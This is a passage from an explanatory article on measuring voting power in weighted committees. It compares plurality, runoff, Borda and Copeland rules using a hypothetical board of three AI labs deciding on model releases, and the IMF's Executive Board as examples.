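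All the measures put A first and C last. But measuring power by whether any change in a member's ranking could change the winner makes A look like a dictator, which it isn't. If B and C both rank release first, limited release second and hold back third, and A ranks them in the opposite order, release wins with 16 points, against 14 for limited release and 12 for hold back, so A gets its last choice. A still scores 1 because on every profile it could change the winner by submitting a different ranking.

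Counting the possible winners avoids this problem, but doesn't show how easily the lab could bring each one about. An option that wins for only one of a lab's six rankings counts as much as an option that wins for three. The index of Kurz and colleagues accounts for this difference, so it seems the better choice for measuring how sensitive decisions are. They don't present it as the only reasonable measure, though. They quote the game theorist Robert Aumann, who compared solution concepts to different kinds of map, each emphasising some features at the expense of others.

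Other researchers studied the voting rule as a whole. In a 1985 study of manipulation, Nitzan measured how often at least one voter could change the result. This measure shows how sensitive a rule is overall, but not which member has the influence.

### Measuring what groups can force

Another approach looks at what groups of members can do and needs no probabilities. Hervé Moulin's *veto functions* (1981) describe which outcomes a group can prevent. Bezalel Peleg's *effectivity functions* (1984) list the sets of options to which each group can confine the outcome. If one of those sets contains only one option, the group can make that option win.

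On the lab board, any two labs can choose the winner under plurality by voting for the same option, since together they have at least 8 of the 14 votes. Under Borda, A and B can still do so, and A and C can if they coordinate their second choices, but B and C can't. If B and C both rank release first, they give it 16 points. B must also rank something second, which gives that option 5 points, and A can add 12 by ranking it first, bringing it to at least 17. B and C can still block any one option by ranking it last, because it then gets at most 12 points while the other two options share at least 30. An effectivity function records that B and C have a joint veto but not joint control under Borda, which can't be seen from C's influence of 0.36.

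An effectivity function has the drawback of being a long list, whereas Kurz and colleagues wanted a single number for each member that would be easy to compare across boards. *Effectivity and power* (Karos and Peters, 2018) combines the two approaches by developing a class of power indices for effectivity functions, with the US legislative system as an example. These indices can take account of the issues at stake, unlike indices that only use a list of winning coalitions.

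### Votes for one option, or along a scale

Researchers had extended power indices to games with several candidates before Kurz and colleagues did. Bolger introduced these games in 1986, and two other teams studied them in 1998 and 2002. In these models, each member votes for one candidate. A single choice is enough for plurality, but plurality runoff, Borda and Copeland also use members' lower rankings.

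More recently, van den Brink, Dimitrov and Rusinowska (2024) introduced an index for votes for a single option in which a group's success can depend on how everyone outside it organises. Under plurality, for example, Lab A's 6 votes win if B and C support different options, but lose if B and C put their combined 8 votes behind the same one. A list of winning and losing coalitions can't represent this, because A on its own would count as both.

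Other models assume that the options lie along a scale. For example, members might choose among several levels of approval, and the outcome might also have several levels. *Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* (2013) extends three standard indices to continuous choices such as tax rates and spending. Indices like these could suit a board's decision on a training compute limit, where the options are numbers. Release decisions are harder to place on a scale. "Vetted cyberdefenders only" and "everyone, but with the biology capabilities removed" differ in more than one way, and neither is obviously more cautious. A measure based on rankings works for both kinds of decision, although it ignores how far apart the options are.

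### What the uniqueness result proves

Power indices usually come with a theorem that only one formula has certain properties. In 2019 Kurz and colleagues wrote that they had tried and failed to find such properties. The 2020 revision proves that the raw index is the only one with a certain pair of properties, adapting results that Dragan and Ortmann obtained for the Penrose-Banzhaf index in the 1990s.

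The first is that it *distributes the swings*. The members' scores must add up to the total number of swings on the board, divided by the number of cases checked for each member. On the lab board under Borda, the sum is (588 + 516 + 312) / 1,080, or about 1.311.

The second property is that the index has an *average potential*. This means we can give every board a single number, its potential, so that each member's score equals that member's contribution to it. To find C's contribution, we fix C's ranking and treat A and B as a two-member board that votes with C's ballot already cast. We do this for each of C's six possible rankings and average the potentials of these smaller boards. C's score must equal the full board's potential minus this average.

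For the raw index, the potential is the sum of the members' scores. The full board's potential is 1.311 and the average potential without C is 1.022, so C's raw score is the difference, 0.289. Dividing this by 4/5 gives C's scaled score, the 0.361 found earlier. A matching theorem holds for the scaled index because it differs from the raw index only by a constant factor for any given number of options.

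The theorem gives a good reason to use this formula if one already accepts counting swings. It is less likely to persuade someone who prefers to ask whether any change could matter, because the first property assumes that the members' scores should add up to the number of swings.

### When there are too many profiles

An ordinary desktop computer can calculate exact scores for a board of three labs with up to five options, but repeating the calculation for many boards can take a long time. *The Art and Beauty of Voting Power* calculated scores for 282,376 distributions of weights under each of a range of voting rules to draw coloured maps of influence on three-member boards. The calculations took several weeks.

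The number of members is a bigger obstacle, because each additional member multiplies the number of profiles by 6, even with only three options. The International Monetary Fund's Executive Board has 24 members, so there are 6²⁴ profiles, or more than 4.7 billion billion. A computer checking a billion profiles per second would need about 150 years to check them all.

For boards of this size, Kurz and colleagues use *Monte Carlo simulation*. The computer draws a large random sample of profiles instead of going through them all, changes one member's ranking each time, and records how often the winner changes. The result is an estimate, but it can be very precise. Mayer gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.7119 to 0.7124 for the United States under plurality, with the voting weights that applied before a 2016 reform. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many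 draws.

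## Which labs gain and which lose under each rule?

Labs A, B and C have 6, 5 and 3 votes, but they have equal power in a yes-or-no vote decided by simple majority. Under most rules, their power becomes unequal when a third option is added. Kurz and colleagues calculated influence for exactly these weights.

| Rule | Options | A (6 votes) | B (5 votes) | C (3 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 3 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
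| | 4 | 0.750 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| | 5 | 0.800 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| Plurality runoff | 3 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.500 |
| | 4 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.500 |
| | 5 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| Borda | 3 | 0.681 | 0.597 | 0.361 |
| | 4 | 0.737 | 0.625 | 0.364 |
| | 5 | 0.763 | 0.646 | 0.384 |
| Copeland | 3 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.551 |
| | 4 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| | 5 | 0.610 | 0.610 | 0.610 |

B has the most influence under Borda however many options there are, and C has the most under Copeland. A does best under Borda with three options but under plurality with four or five.

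These scores assume impartial culture and sincere voting, meaning that every lab reports its true ranking. Mayer defends sincere voting by arguing that voters may answer to people who value honesty, and that they often lack the information to gain from misreporting. The point about information seems weak for a board of three labs that talk to each other before every vote. A lab can also have influence without getting its way. *Successful Voting in Weighted Committees and Shareholder Meetings* (Hörner, Mayer and Napel, 2025) points out that a member might be able to choose among several winners and still rank all of them below its favourite.

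### Plurality: A wins unless B and C agree

The plurality scores are easy to work out by hand, because A, with 6 votes, loses only when B and C cast their combined 8 votes for the same rival option.

With m options, the chance that C's first choice is the same as B's is 1/m. A has no influence in those cases and is as powerful as a dictator in all the others, so

influence of A = 1 − 1/m

B can affect the outcome only when A and C have different first choices, which has probability (m − 1)/m. In that case, C's favourite wins if B also ranks it first, and otherwise A's favourite wins.

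Now draw two random rankings for B, an old one and a new one. The winner changes only if C's favourite is on top of one ranking and not the other, which has probability 2 × (1/m) × (m − 1)/m. For a dictator, the winner changes whenever the two rankings have different first choices, which has probability (m − 1)/m. (The two draws might produce the same ranking, but this possibility reduces both probabilities in the same proportion.) B is therefore 2/m times as powerful as a dictator whenever A and C disagree. Multiplying by the chance that they disagree gives

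influence of B = 2(m − 1)/m²

The same argument works for C, with A and B as the other two labs. The formulas give 2/3 and 4/9 for three options, 3/4 and 3/8 for four, and 4/5 and 8/25 for five, which match the table.

Under plurality, B's five votes give it no more influence than the smallest lab's three, because each can beat A only by voting with the other. As the number of options grows, the two are less likely to choose the same one by chance. With ten options, A's influence is 0.9 and the others have 0.18 each. In the limit, A becomes a dictator with 43 percent of the votes, so A benefits from anything that adds options to the ballot.

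This limit depends heavily on the assumption of impartial culture. If B and C shared a general view about safety, they wouldn't pick their first choices at random from ten options, and A would be much further from being a dictator.

### Runoff: two finalists and a judge

Under a plurality runoff, two labs that share a first choice still win immediately, because any two have a majority. If all three labs have different first choices, C's option drops out and C decides between A's and B's options in a second vote. A's extra vote over B therefore no longer matters.

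This makes C's influence easy to calculate. If A and B agree, C has none. If they disagree, the winner is whichever of their two favourites C ranks higher. A new random ranking reverses that preference half the time, whereas it would change a dictator's first choice with probability (m − 1)/m. A and B also disagree with probability (m − 1)/m, so the two fractions cancel:

influence of C = (m − 1)/m × (1/2) ÷ ((m − 1)/m) = 1/2

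C's score is therefore exactly 0.5 for any number of options. C can often choose between A's and B's favourites, but it can't make an option win if neither A nor B ranks it first. This is why limited release lost the runoff in the original release decision.

For A, suppose that there are three options and that B and C have different favourites, which happens two thirds of the time. There are two equally likely cases:

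- C ranks B's favourite last. Whatever A ranks first then wins, so A has full control.
- C ranks B's favourite second. A can still make B's or C's favourite win by ranking it first. If A ranks the remaining option first, though, C sides with B in the runoff. Four of A's six rankings lead to B's favourite and two to C's, which gives A 16 swings out of a dictator's 24.

A's influence is thus 2/3 × (1 + 16/24)/2 = 5/9, or 0.556. B's is the same, because swapping A and B doesn't change the argument. With m options, each has an influence of (2m − 1)/(3m), which rises towards 2/3 but stays below it, so adding options can't bring A close to dictatorship under a runoff. Instant runoff gives the same scores because, with three labs, it always selects the same winner as the runoff.

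### Copeland: any two labs beat the third

Copeland's rule compares options two at a time, and in each comparison any two labs outvote the third, so weights of 6, 5 and 3 give the labs the same power as weights of 1, 1 and 1. Kurz and colleagues show that this equality holds for any number of options.

With three options, 12 of the 216 profiles produce a cycle, and the fixed tie-breaking order then picks the winner. Although that order may favour an option, it treats the labs alike, so their three exact scores stay equal.

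The *Schulze rule*, another way of resolving cycles, would favour A. The 2019 version of their paper also covers this rule, which the Wikimedia Foundation has used. Like Copeland, it chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one. In a three-option cycle, it in effect ignores the result with the smallest majority. On this board that is always the 8 to 6 vote of B and C against A, so A's first choice wins every cycle. The scores become 0.597 for A and 0.528 for each of the others. The charter's tie-breaking clause would put A ahead even though it applies to only one profile in eighteen, and a lab that skipped the clause might not notice.

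### Borda: why B gains and C loses

A's score is almost the same under Borda as under plurality with three options, but the two scores come about differently. The hand count for Borda reduced the other two labs' rankings to six cases, each with at most 24 swings for the third lab. Here are A's swings under the two rules.

| How B's and C's rankings compare | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| same ranking | 0 | 10 |
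| same first choice, other two reversed | 0 | 10 |
| exact opposites | 24 | 24 |
| each of the three other cases | 24 | 18 |
| Total out of 144 | 96 | 98 |

Plurality gives A full control in four cases and none in the other two. Under Borda, A usually has less than full control, but it can sometimes win even when B and C agree on a first choice, as it did in an earlier example by ranking release first and B and C's joint favourite last. A's totals under the two rules are 98 and 96, so it has little reason to care which one the board adopts. B and C do have reason to care, because replacing plurality with Borda raises B's influence from 0.444 to 0.597 and lowers C's from 0.444 to 0.361.

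B gains under this rule because it can defeat an option that both other labs rank first. Suppose A and C both rank release first, limited release second and hold back third. If B ranks limited release first, hold back second and release third, limited release wins by 19 points to 18. Under each of the other three rules, release would win however B voted.

C can't do the same to A and B. If they submitted that shared ranking and C submitted B's, release would win by 22 points to 17.

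C's difficulties are clearest in comparison with Copeland. The two rules give C the same number of swings in four of the six cases, and all of its losses come from the other two, in which either A or B ranks the other's favourite last but their rankings aren't exact opposites. For example:

| Lab | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | release | limited release | hold back |
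| B | hold back | release | limited release |

Under Copeland, C can make holding back win by ranking it first, because B and C then outvote A in both of that option's pairwise contests. Under Borda, release has 17 points before C votes, 12 from A and 5 from B's second place. Holding back has 10, and C can add at most 6, which still leaves it one point behind release, so C cannot change the result.

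In a two-way contest, C's 3 votes count as much as 5 would whenever the larger labs disagree. Borda adds up points instead, so C can decide the result only if its 3 votes can close the gap between the leading options.

### What more options do

Of the four rules, only plurality reduces any lab's influence on this board when options are added. For the other rules, Kurz and colleagues describe two opposing effects. With more options, there are more profiles in which some change in a lab's ranking would alter the winner, but a smaller fraction of its possible changes do so, compared with a dictator's. The first effect is stronger for all three labs under Borda and Copeland. Under the runoff, it is stronger for A and B, while the two effects cancel exactly for C. Kurz and colleagues warn that the balance can differ on other boards.

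Whether A prefers Borda or plurality therefore depends on the decisions it expects. With four options, A scores 0.750 under plurality and 0.737 under Borda. With five, it scores 0.800 and 0.763. A's gains from plurality are small compared with B's losses. With five options, B has half as much influence under plurality as under Borda.

### Boards with other weights

Kurz and colleagues mapped every possible distribution of votes among three members to see how far such advice holds in general. Each point in a triangle represents one distribution, with all the votes going to one member at each corner and an equal split at the centre. On the maps of influence-maximising rules, a point's colour shows which rule gives a chosen member the most influence.

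For three options, the derivations above for plurality, the runoff and Copeland used only two facts about the weights, that all three are different and that no lab has a majority. The scores for these rules are therefore the same on every board where both hold, and only Borda's depend on the exact weights. Counting Borda's six cases for general weights leads to the following advice.

| Position on the board | Best rule with three options | Influence |
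|---|---|---|
| Majority holder | plurality, runoff or Copeland | 1 |
| Largest, no majority | usually Borda | 0.667 or more |
| Second, with more than a third | usually Borda | 0.597 to 0.667 |
| Second, with less than a third | runoff | 0.556 |
| Smallest, nobody has a majority | Copeland | 0.551 |

A lab with a majority of the votes is a dictator under every rule except Borda. Under Borda with three options, a lab needs more than two thirds of the votes to be a dictator. The other labs should want Borda because it is the only one of the four rules that can leave them any influence against a majority holder.

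When no lab has a majority, the largest lab does at least as well under Borda as under plurality on most boards, and sometimes much better. If B had 4 votes instead of 5, A's influence would be 0.792 under Borda and 0.667 under plurality. Mayer identifies an exception when the weights are close together and the second-largest lab has more than a third of the votes, as with 35, 34 and 31 votes. On that board, the largest lab's influence under Borda is only 0.611, so it does better under plurality.

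This exception applies exactly when twice the largest lab's votes is less than the second's votes plus twice the smallest's. It applies on the board with 35, 34 and 31 votes, where 70 is well below 96. It doesn't apply on the board with 6, 5 and 3 votes, where 12 is just above 11, so A is only just on the Borda side.

If the second-largest lab has more than a third of the votes, it always has more influence under Borda than under plurality. Its influence under Borda reaches 0.667 on a board with 46, 45 and 9 votes. Such a lab also has more influence under Borda than under the runoff, except on some boards where the largest lab's lead over it is more than half of the smallest lab's votes. With weights of 49, 34 and 17, for instance, the lead is 15 and half the smallest lab's votes is 8.5, and the second lab scores 0.542 under Borda and 0.556 under the runoff.

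If B has less than a third of the votes, its influence under Borda can't exceed 0.486. In the example where B has only 4 votes, its influence is 0.403 under Borda and 0.444 under plurality, and it does best under the runoff.

The smallest lab has the same ceiling of 0.486 under Borda, so Copeland is its best rule on any board without a majority holder. Between plurality and Borda, Mayer finds that it should choose plurality if the other two labs each have more than a third of the weight. If only the largest lab has more than a third, Borda is better when the weights are similar, and plurality is better when the largest lab is close to a majority.

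The two larger labs have nearly the same influence under Copeland and the runoff. In describing their maps, Kurz and colleagues write that Copeland gives these labs more influence, but in their table the runoff is ahead with three options, 0.556 to 0.551, which agrees with the counts above. With four options Copeland is ahead, 0.585 to 0.583. Neither lab would have much reason to hold up a charter over such a small difference. C, however, would gain 0.051 from Copeland with three options and 0.110 with five.

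### If the labs voted on the rule

Suppose labs A, B and C, with 6, 5 and 3 votes, cared only about influence and chose their voting rule by majority votes between two rules at a time. With three options per decision, A and B would both rank Borda first, so it would beat any alternative by 11 votes to 3, although it is the worst of the four rules for C.

If the labs expected decisions with four options, they couldn't settle the matter this way, because their preferences over voting rules would form a Condorcet cycle. Plurality would beat Borda by 9 to 5, with A and C in favour, though C does only very slightly better under plurality (0.375 to 0.364). Borda would beat Copeland by 11 to 3, with A and B in favour. Copeland would beat plurality by 8 to 6, with B and C in favour. Adding the runoff wouldn't break the cycle, since all three labs prefer Copeland to it.

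With five options, C has more influence under Borda (0.384) than under plurality (0.320), so it would side with B in a vote between those two rules. Borda would again beat every other rule.

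## When do the weights stop mattering?

Under Copeland, labs A, B and C make the same decisions with 6, 5 and 3 votes as they would with one vote each. Kurz and colleagues call two boards with different weights *equivalent* if both use the same rule and choose the same winner on every profile. They disregard the members' names, so a board with weights of 3, 1 and 1 is equivalent to one with 1, 3 and 1. If a lab negotiates for more votes and the new board is equivalent to the old one, with every lab in the same position, the extra votes don't change any decision.

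### Counting the boards that really differ

A board can divide votes among three labs in infinitely many ways, but only a limited number of these divisions lead to different decisions. Kurz and colleagues counted the distinct boards for Borda, Copeland, plurality and antiplurality (in which members vote against their last choice), but not for the runoff.

| Members | Options | Copeland | Plurality | Antiplurality | Borda |
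|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 51 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 505 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 | at least 2,251 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 34 | 19 | 5,255 |
| 5 | 3 | 27 | 852 | 263 | over 1.15 million |
| 6 | 3 | 138 | over 147,000 | at least 33,583 | over 1.15 million |

Some figures are lower bounds because the computers ran out of memory or time. Some of the searches ran for more than six months. Mayer and Napel's *Weighted Scoring Committees* (2021) gives the same figures of 6, 51 and 5 for plurality, Borda and antiplurality with three members and three options.

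Copeland has so few distinct boards because the weights matter only through which groups of labs have a majority. Those groups determine the result of every two-way contest, whether there are three contests or forty-five, so adding options never increases the number of distinct boards.

Plurality also depends on how the labs' weights compare when each lab supports a different option. But three labs can rank at most three options first, so adding a fourth or fifth option creates no new boards.

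Under Borda, the number of points matters too. With three options, a lab gives one option either 1 or 2 more points per vote than another, so the winner can depend on whether twice A's votes exceed B's plus twice C's, or whether twice B's votes exceed A's plus C's. On a triangular map of all possible weights, each comparison corresponds to a line, and crossing a line can change the winner on some profiles. With four options, the gap can also be 3 points, which adds lines.

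Some rules of this type are more sensitive than Borda. They give 1 point for first place, 0 for last, and something in between for second. Borda is equivalent to giving half a point for second place. Kurz and colleagues found more than 160 distinct boards when second place was worth a quarter of a point, and at least 229 when it was worth 0.9. Borda probably has fewer because its steps are equal, so many of the comparisons coincide.

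Under antiplurality with three labs and four options, at least one option has no votes against it, so the sizes of the votes against the others have no effect on the result. Only the number of labs with any votes matters, so the count falls to three. If the labs hold 98, 1 and 1 percent of the votes, the largest has no more influence than either of the others.

### The four Copeland boards

With three labs, every Copeland board is one of these:

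| Distribution of votes | Simplest weights | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| One lab has more than half | 1, 0, 0 | That lab is a dictator |
| One lab has exactly half, and the other two share the rest | 2, 1, 1 | The others can tie with the largest lab if they unite, but can't beat it |
| Two labs have half each | 1, 1, 0 | The two tie whenever they disagree, and the third lab has no votes |
| All three have votes, and each has less than half | 1, 1, 1 | Any two labs beat the third |

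Weights of 6, 5 and 3 belong in the last row, as do weights of 49, 49 and 1. Under plurality, that row splits into three kinds of board, depending on whether one lab is the largest, two tie for the lead, or all three are equal. The lab board is the first kind, and the simplest weights that give the same plurality results are 3, 2 and 2.

These results don't extend to every rule that selects the Condorcet winner. *Black's rule* chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Kurz and colleagues compare boards with weights of 6, 4, 3 and 4, 4, 2. On both boards any two members can outvote the third, so the boards are equivalent under Copeland. Suppose the members rank three options c, a, b; a, b, c; and b, c, a, respectively. The majorities form a cycle, so Black's rule picks the Borda winner, which is c on the first board with 15 points and a on the second with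 12.

### What more votes would buy

Suppose votes are allocated according to compute, and C gains votes by building new data centres while A stays at 6 votes and B at 5. The table shows C's influence when there are three options, calculated with the same counting method as for the three-lab board.

| C's votes | C's share | Copeland | Runoff | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.361 |
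| 4.5 | 29% | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.486 |
| 10 | 48% | 0.551 | 0.556 | 0.667 | 0.792 |
| 12 | 52% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.903 |
| 23 | 68% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If C expands by half, from 3 votes to 4.5, it gains no influence under Copeland, the runoff or plurality. Under Borda, its influence rises from 0.361 to 0.486. B's influence falls the most, from 0.597 to 0.486, while A's falls only from 0.681 to 0.667. B and C then have equal influence, although B still has more votes.

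Under Copeland, C could more than triple its votes and become by far the largest lab without gaining any influence. Two more votes would then make it a dictator. So Copeland gives a lab little reason to buy compute to gain votes until it gets near half of the total, and a very strong reason after that. Borda rewards extra votes more evenly, but with A at 6 votes and B at 5, C still has the same influence anywhere between 2 votes and 3.5.

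Kurz and colleagues don't take a side on whether sensitivity to weights is desirable. Sensitivity can encourage people to invest in voting shares, which may be what a company wants. A safety board probably doesn't want to give labs another reason to race for chips, so the three less sensitive rules look better on that count, as long as no lab is close to a majority.

Sensitivity also affects how accurately a board has to measure compute. Kurz and colleagues point out that polling errors matter less when the true shares lie well inside a large group of equivalent distributions. The same is true of errors in a compute audit. Under Copeland, a rough estimate would be enough for a lab with a fifth of the votes, but an accounting error could make a lab with about half the votes a dictator.

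### How many votes make a dictator

A member with more than half the votes gets its first choice under plurality, the runoff and Copeland, because that choice has a majority of first places and wins every two-way contest.

Under Borda, a majority may not be enough. Suppose one lab has a share s of the votes and there are m options. Its first choice is in the most danger when all the other labs rank that option last and rank the large lab's second choice first. The scores, as a fraction of the total votes, are then

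first choice: s(m − 1)

second choice: s(m − 2) + (1 − s)(m − 1)

The large lab gives its first choice one more point per vote than its second, a lead of s. The others give the second choice a lead of (1 − s)(m − 1). The large lab therefore wins for certain only if

s > (1 − s)(m − 1), which simplifies to s > (m − 1)/m

The threshold for dictatorship under Borda is two thirds of the weight with three options, three quarters with four and 90 percent with ten. Borda noticed this in 1781, according to Kurz and colleagues. Adding options therefore makes dictatorship harder under Borda, but under plurality it brings the largest lab on the three-lab board closer to dictatorship.

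The same kind of calculation applies to blocking an option. In *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, Kondratev and Nesterov (2018) asked how large a group must be to guarantee that the option it ranks last loses, even if its members disagree about everything else. With three options, more than half the votes is enough under Borda and the runoff, but plurality requires more than two thirds. More than half is also enough under Copeland, because an option that a majority ranks last loses every head-to-head contest. In the original release decision, B and C had 57 percent of the votes and both ranked release last, yet release won under plurality.

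Under Borda with three options, a majority can always block its last choice but can't always impose its first. Kondratev and Nesterov conclude that Borda is among the best of the rules they studied for protecting minorities, along with Black's rule and a more complicated veto procedure. They looked only at worst cases and did not consider strategic voting, so their thresholds give guarantees but little information about how often a majority would actually lose.

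### How 52 percent can lose

Suppose one lab has 52 percent of the votes, the share that one proposed international AI project would give to a single country. It ranks release first, limited release second and holding back third. The other labs share the remaining 48 percent and all rank limited release first, holding back second and release third. For every 100 votes, the Borda points are as follows.

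| Option | From the 52 percent | From the 48 percent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 104 | 0 | 104 |
| Limited release | 52 | 96 | 148 |
| Hold back | 0 | 48 | 48 |

Limited release wins easily, although a majority of the votes put release first. With these rankings, the large lab would lose by 132 points to 134 even if it held 66 percent of the votes.

But of the six rankings that the other labs could share, only the one in the table defeats release, the majority's first choice. If they had ranked release second instead of last, it would have won by 152 points to 148. It would also have won if they had all put holding back first. If two labs held 24 percent each and ranked the options independently, 5 of their 36 possible pairs of rankings, or about 14 percent, would defeat release.

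The large lab also has to rank the options sincerely, since it could have saved release by moving limited release to last place.

### Safeguard or defect?

Under Borda, an option can lose with 52 percent of the first places, which supporters of majority rule will find hard to accept. The usual defence is that the majority gives up little here, since it gets its second choice instead of its first, while the minority avoids its last. Borda treats positions in a ranking as a rough guide to how strongly the labs feel.

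Baharad and Nitzan (2002), in *Ameliorating Majority Decisiveness through Expression of Preference Intensity*, compare the Borda rule with more familiar ways to protect a minority. A supermajority requirement generally favours the status quo, and special constitutional protections favour the minority, but Borda treats all the options alike. This is attractive for a safety board because the rule itself doesn't favour either release or restraint. The drawback, according to Baharad and Nitzan in *Condorcet vs. Borda in light of a dual majoritarian approach*, is an erosion of the majority principle. They say the seriousness of both problems depends partly on how often each occurs.

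Nitzan and Nitzan (2024), in *Balancing democracy*, tried to quantify this trade-off. They measure how much each rule disregards when majority rule and Borda disagree about two options. For majority rule, this is the Borda winner's lead in points, divided by its total points. For Borda, it is the majority's lead in votes, divided by the number of votes in the majority.

In the 52 percent case, following the majority would cost (148 − 104)/148, or about 0.30, and following Borda would cost (52 − 48)/52, or about 0.08. By this measure Borda makes the better choice. Across their simulated elections, however, Nitzan and Nitzan found that majority rule was less costly than Borda on average. (Plurality did better still against majority rule, which is surprising given how few voting theorists like it.)

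It's not clear how much a board should rely on these averages. The simulations used many equal voters instead of a few large blocs, and the two losses are percentages of different things. Nitzan and Nitzan also assume that the two principles matter equally, and someone who cares more about majorities would reject that assumption.

A more basic objection is that rankings may be a very poor measure of strength of feeling. The 48 percent might consider release only slightly worse than holding back. The result also depends on an option that nobody ranked first, since release would have beaten limited release by 52 to 48 if holding back had not been on the ballot. A defender of Borda can reply that the labs revealed something by placing holding back between the other two options. The force of the objection depends largely on whether one accepts this reply.

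There is another reason to see the result as a safeguard on a board of labs. The case for majority rule is strongest when each vote belongs to a different person, but here a single company could be the majority if it has more chips than all its rivals combined.

But Borda doesn't specifically guard against recklessness, because it can also overrule the most cautious lab. If the large lab ranked holding back first, limited release second and release third, and the others ranked limited release first, release second and holding back third, limited release would win by the same 148 points to 104.

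### Should power follow votes?

Borda also comes closest to giving the three labs influence in proportion to their votes. Kurz and colleagues measure the mismatch by adding up the absolute differences between each member's share of the total influence and its share of the votes.

For weights of 6, 5 and 3 and three options, the results are as follows.

| | A | B | C | Distance from vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
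| Share of votes | 42.9% | 35.7% | 21.4% | |
| Share of influence: Borda | 41.5% | 36.4% | 22.0% | 2.66% |
| Share of influence: plurality | 42.9% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 14.29% |
| Share of influence: runoff | 34.5% | 34.5% | 31.0% | 19.21% |
| Share of influence: Copeland | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 23.81% |

Under Borda, the unrounded differences are 1.33, 0.73 and 0.61 percentage points, adding up to about 2.66. Under plurality, A's share of the influence matches its share of the votes exactly, and the whole distance comes from B and C. With five options, the distance calculated from this board's influence scores is about 0.6 percent under Borda but 27 percent under plurality.

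Kurz and colleagues found that Borda had the smallest distance between votes and power for most distributions of votes among three members, with either three or four options. They therefore call it the most transparent of the rules. Citizens who see their country's votes in an international body will usually assume those votes reflect its power, and a rule that keeps the two close avoids cases like Luxembourg's.

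This argument is good if the founders chose the weights to represent the power each member should have, but weaker if the weights are only a convenient measure of size. A lab with twice as much compute may face twice as much disruption from a bad decision, and it might refuse to join a board where it counted for no more than a small rival. But it doesn't necessarily know twice as much about safety. Financial stakes are an even more awkward basis for power, because the lab that would earn the most from a release would also have the most say over it.

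Copeland's rule would give the labs equal power despite their unequal votes, as long as every lab held less than half the votes. If the founders wanted equal power, giving each lab one vote would be safer, because each lab's power would be clear from the charter and no lab could become a dictator by buying more chips.

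## At the IMF, did the rule or the weights shift more power?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble, and its members can argue for years over small changes in their votes. Kurz and colleagues used its board to compare the effects of changing the voting weights and changing the voting rule. According to their figures, switching from plurality to a runoff would have shifted more influence than a reform of the weights that took five years to come into force.

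### How the Board gets its votes

The IMF's Executive Board handles most daily business and elects the Managing Director, who runs the organisation. The Board had 24 directors when Kurz and colleagues studied it. The United States, China, Japan, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia each had its own director. The other 182 countries formed 17 groups, each with one director who cast all the group's votes together.

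A country's votes at the IMF depend mainly on its *quota*, which here means its financial contribution, not the total needed to pass a proposal. *Weighted voting on the IMF Managing Director* (Mayer and Napel, 2020) explains that each country gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the IMF's unit of account) in its quota, plus an equal share of the "basic votes", which make up 5.502 percent of all votes. The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes and Tuvalu, the smallest member, has about 0.03 percent.

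In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed on a reform that moved votes towards emerging economies. Key parts of it needed the consent of three fifths of the members, holding 85 percent of the votes. The United States had 16.75 percent, so those parts could not take effect without its consent. It had still not consented more than three years later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014). The new weights took effect in 2016. China's share rose from 3.80 to 6.07 percent, while the US share fell only from 16.72 to 16.47 percent.

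### An election by an undefined majority

Any IMF governor or executive director can nominate a candidate for Managing Director. If there are more than three candidates, the Board draws up a shortlist of three based on the directors' weighted indications of support. The IMF (2016) announced that the Board could then choose "by a majority of the votes cast" but would aim for consensus. The IMF described this procedure as similar to the one it had used in the previous round, although Kurz and colleagues present it as new.

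With three candidates, there may be no majority. Kurz and colleagues asked the IMF what it would do in that case and did not get a definition. Mayer and Napel give an example in which directors with 28.91 percent of the votes support candidate X, 40.43 percent support Y and 30.66 percent support Z. Suppose also that X's supporters rank Z second and everyone else ranks X second. Y wins under plurality. In a runoff, X drops out and Z beats Y by 59.57 to 40.43. X wins under Copeland because it beats Y by 59.57 to 40.43 and Z by 69.34 to 30.66. Each candidate can therefore claim some version of a majority.

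Mayer and Napel argue that the missing definition matters even if the Board always reaches a consensus, because negotiators know how a formal vote would go and the "consensus" candidate has probably won an informal vote already. Their argument is plausible but hard to check, since the IMF publishes little about how it chooses its leader.

### The calculation

Kurz and colleagues estimated every director's influence with the old and new weights under plurality, plurality runoff and Copeland. They assumed three candidates, sincere voting and impartial culture. They ran enough Monte Carlo draws that every difference between a member's scores was statistically significant, except for Japan, whose influence under plurality hardly changed.

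The calculation leaves out Borda, presumably because a count of points is hard to describe as a majority of votes. Borda is the rule that responds most to weights on the three-lab board.

These are the results for some of the members. The last two columns use the new weights.

| Member | Votes, old and new | Plurality, old weights | Plurality, new weights | Runoff | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
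| United States | 16.72%, 16.47% | 0.713 | 0.703 | 0.665 | 0.679 |
| China | 3.80%, 6.07% | 0.122 | 0.197 | 0.221 | 0.214 |
| Netherlands' group | 6.56%, 5.41% | 0.209 | 0.176 | 0.198 | 0.191 |
| Germany | 5.80%, 5.31% | 0.185 | 0.172 | 0.195 | 0.188 |
| Brazil's group | 2.61%, 3.06% | 0.084 | 0.099 | 0.115 | 0.110 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.80%, 2.01% | 0.090 | 0.065 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| Argentina's group | 1.84%, 1.59% | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.061 | 0.057 |

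The United States has the most influence under plurality, less under Copeland, and the least under a runoff. This order is reversed for each of the other 23 members.

### Why the United States does best under plurality

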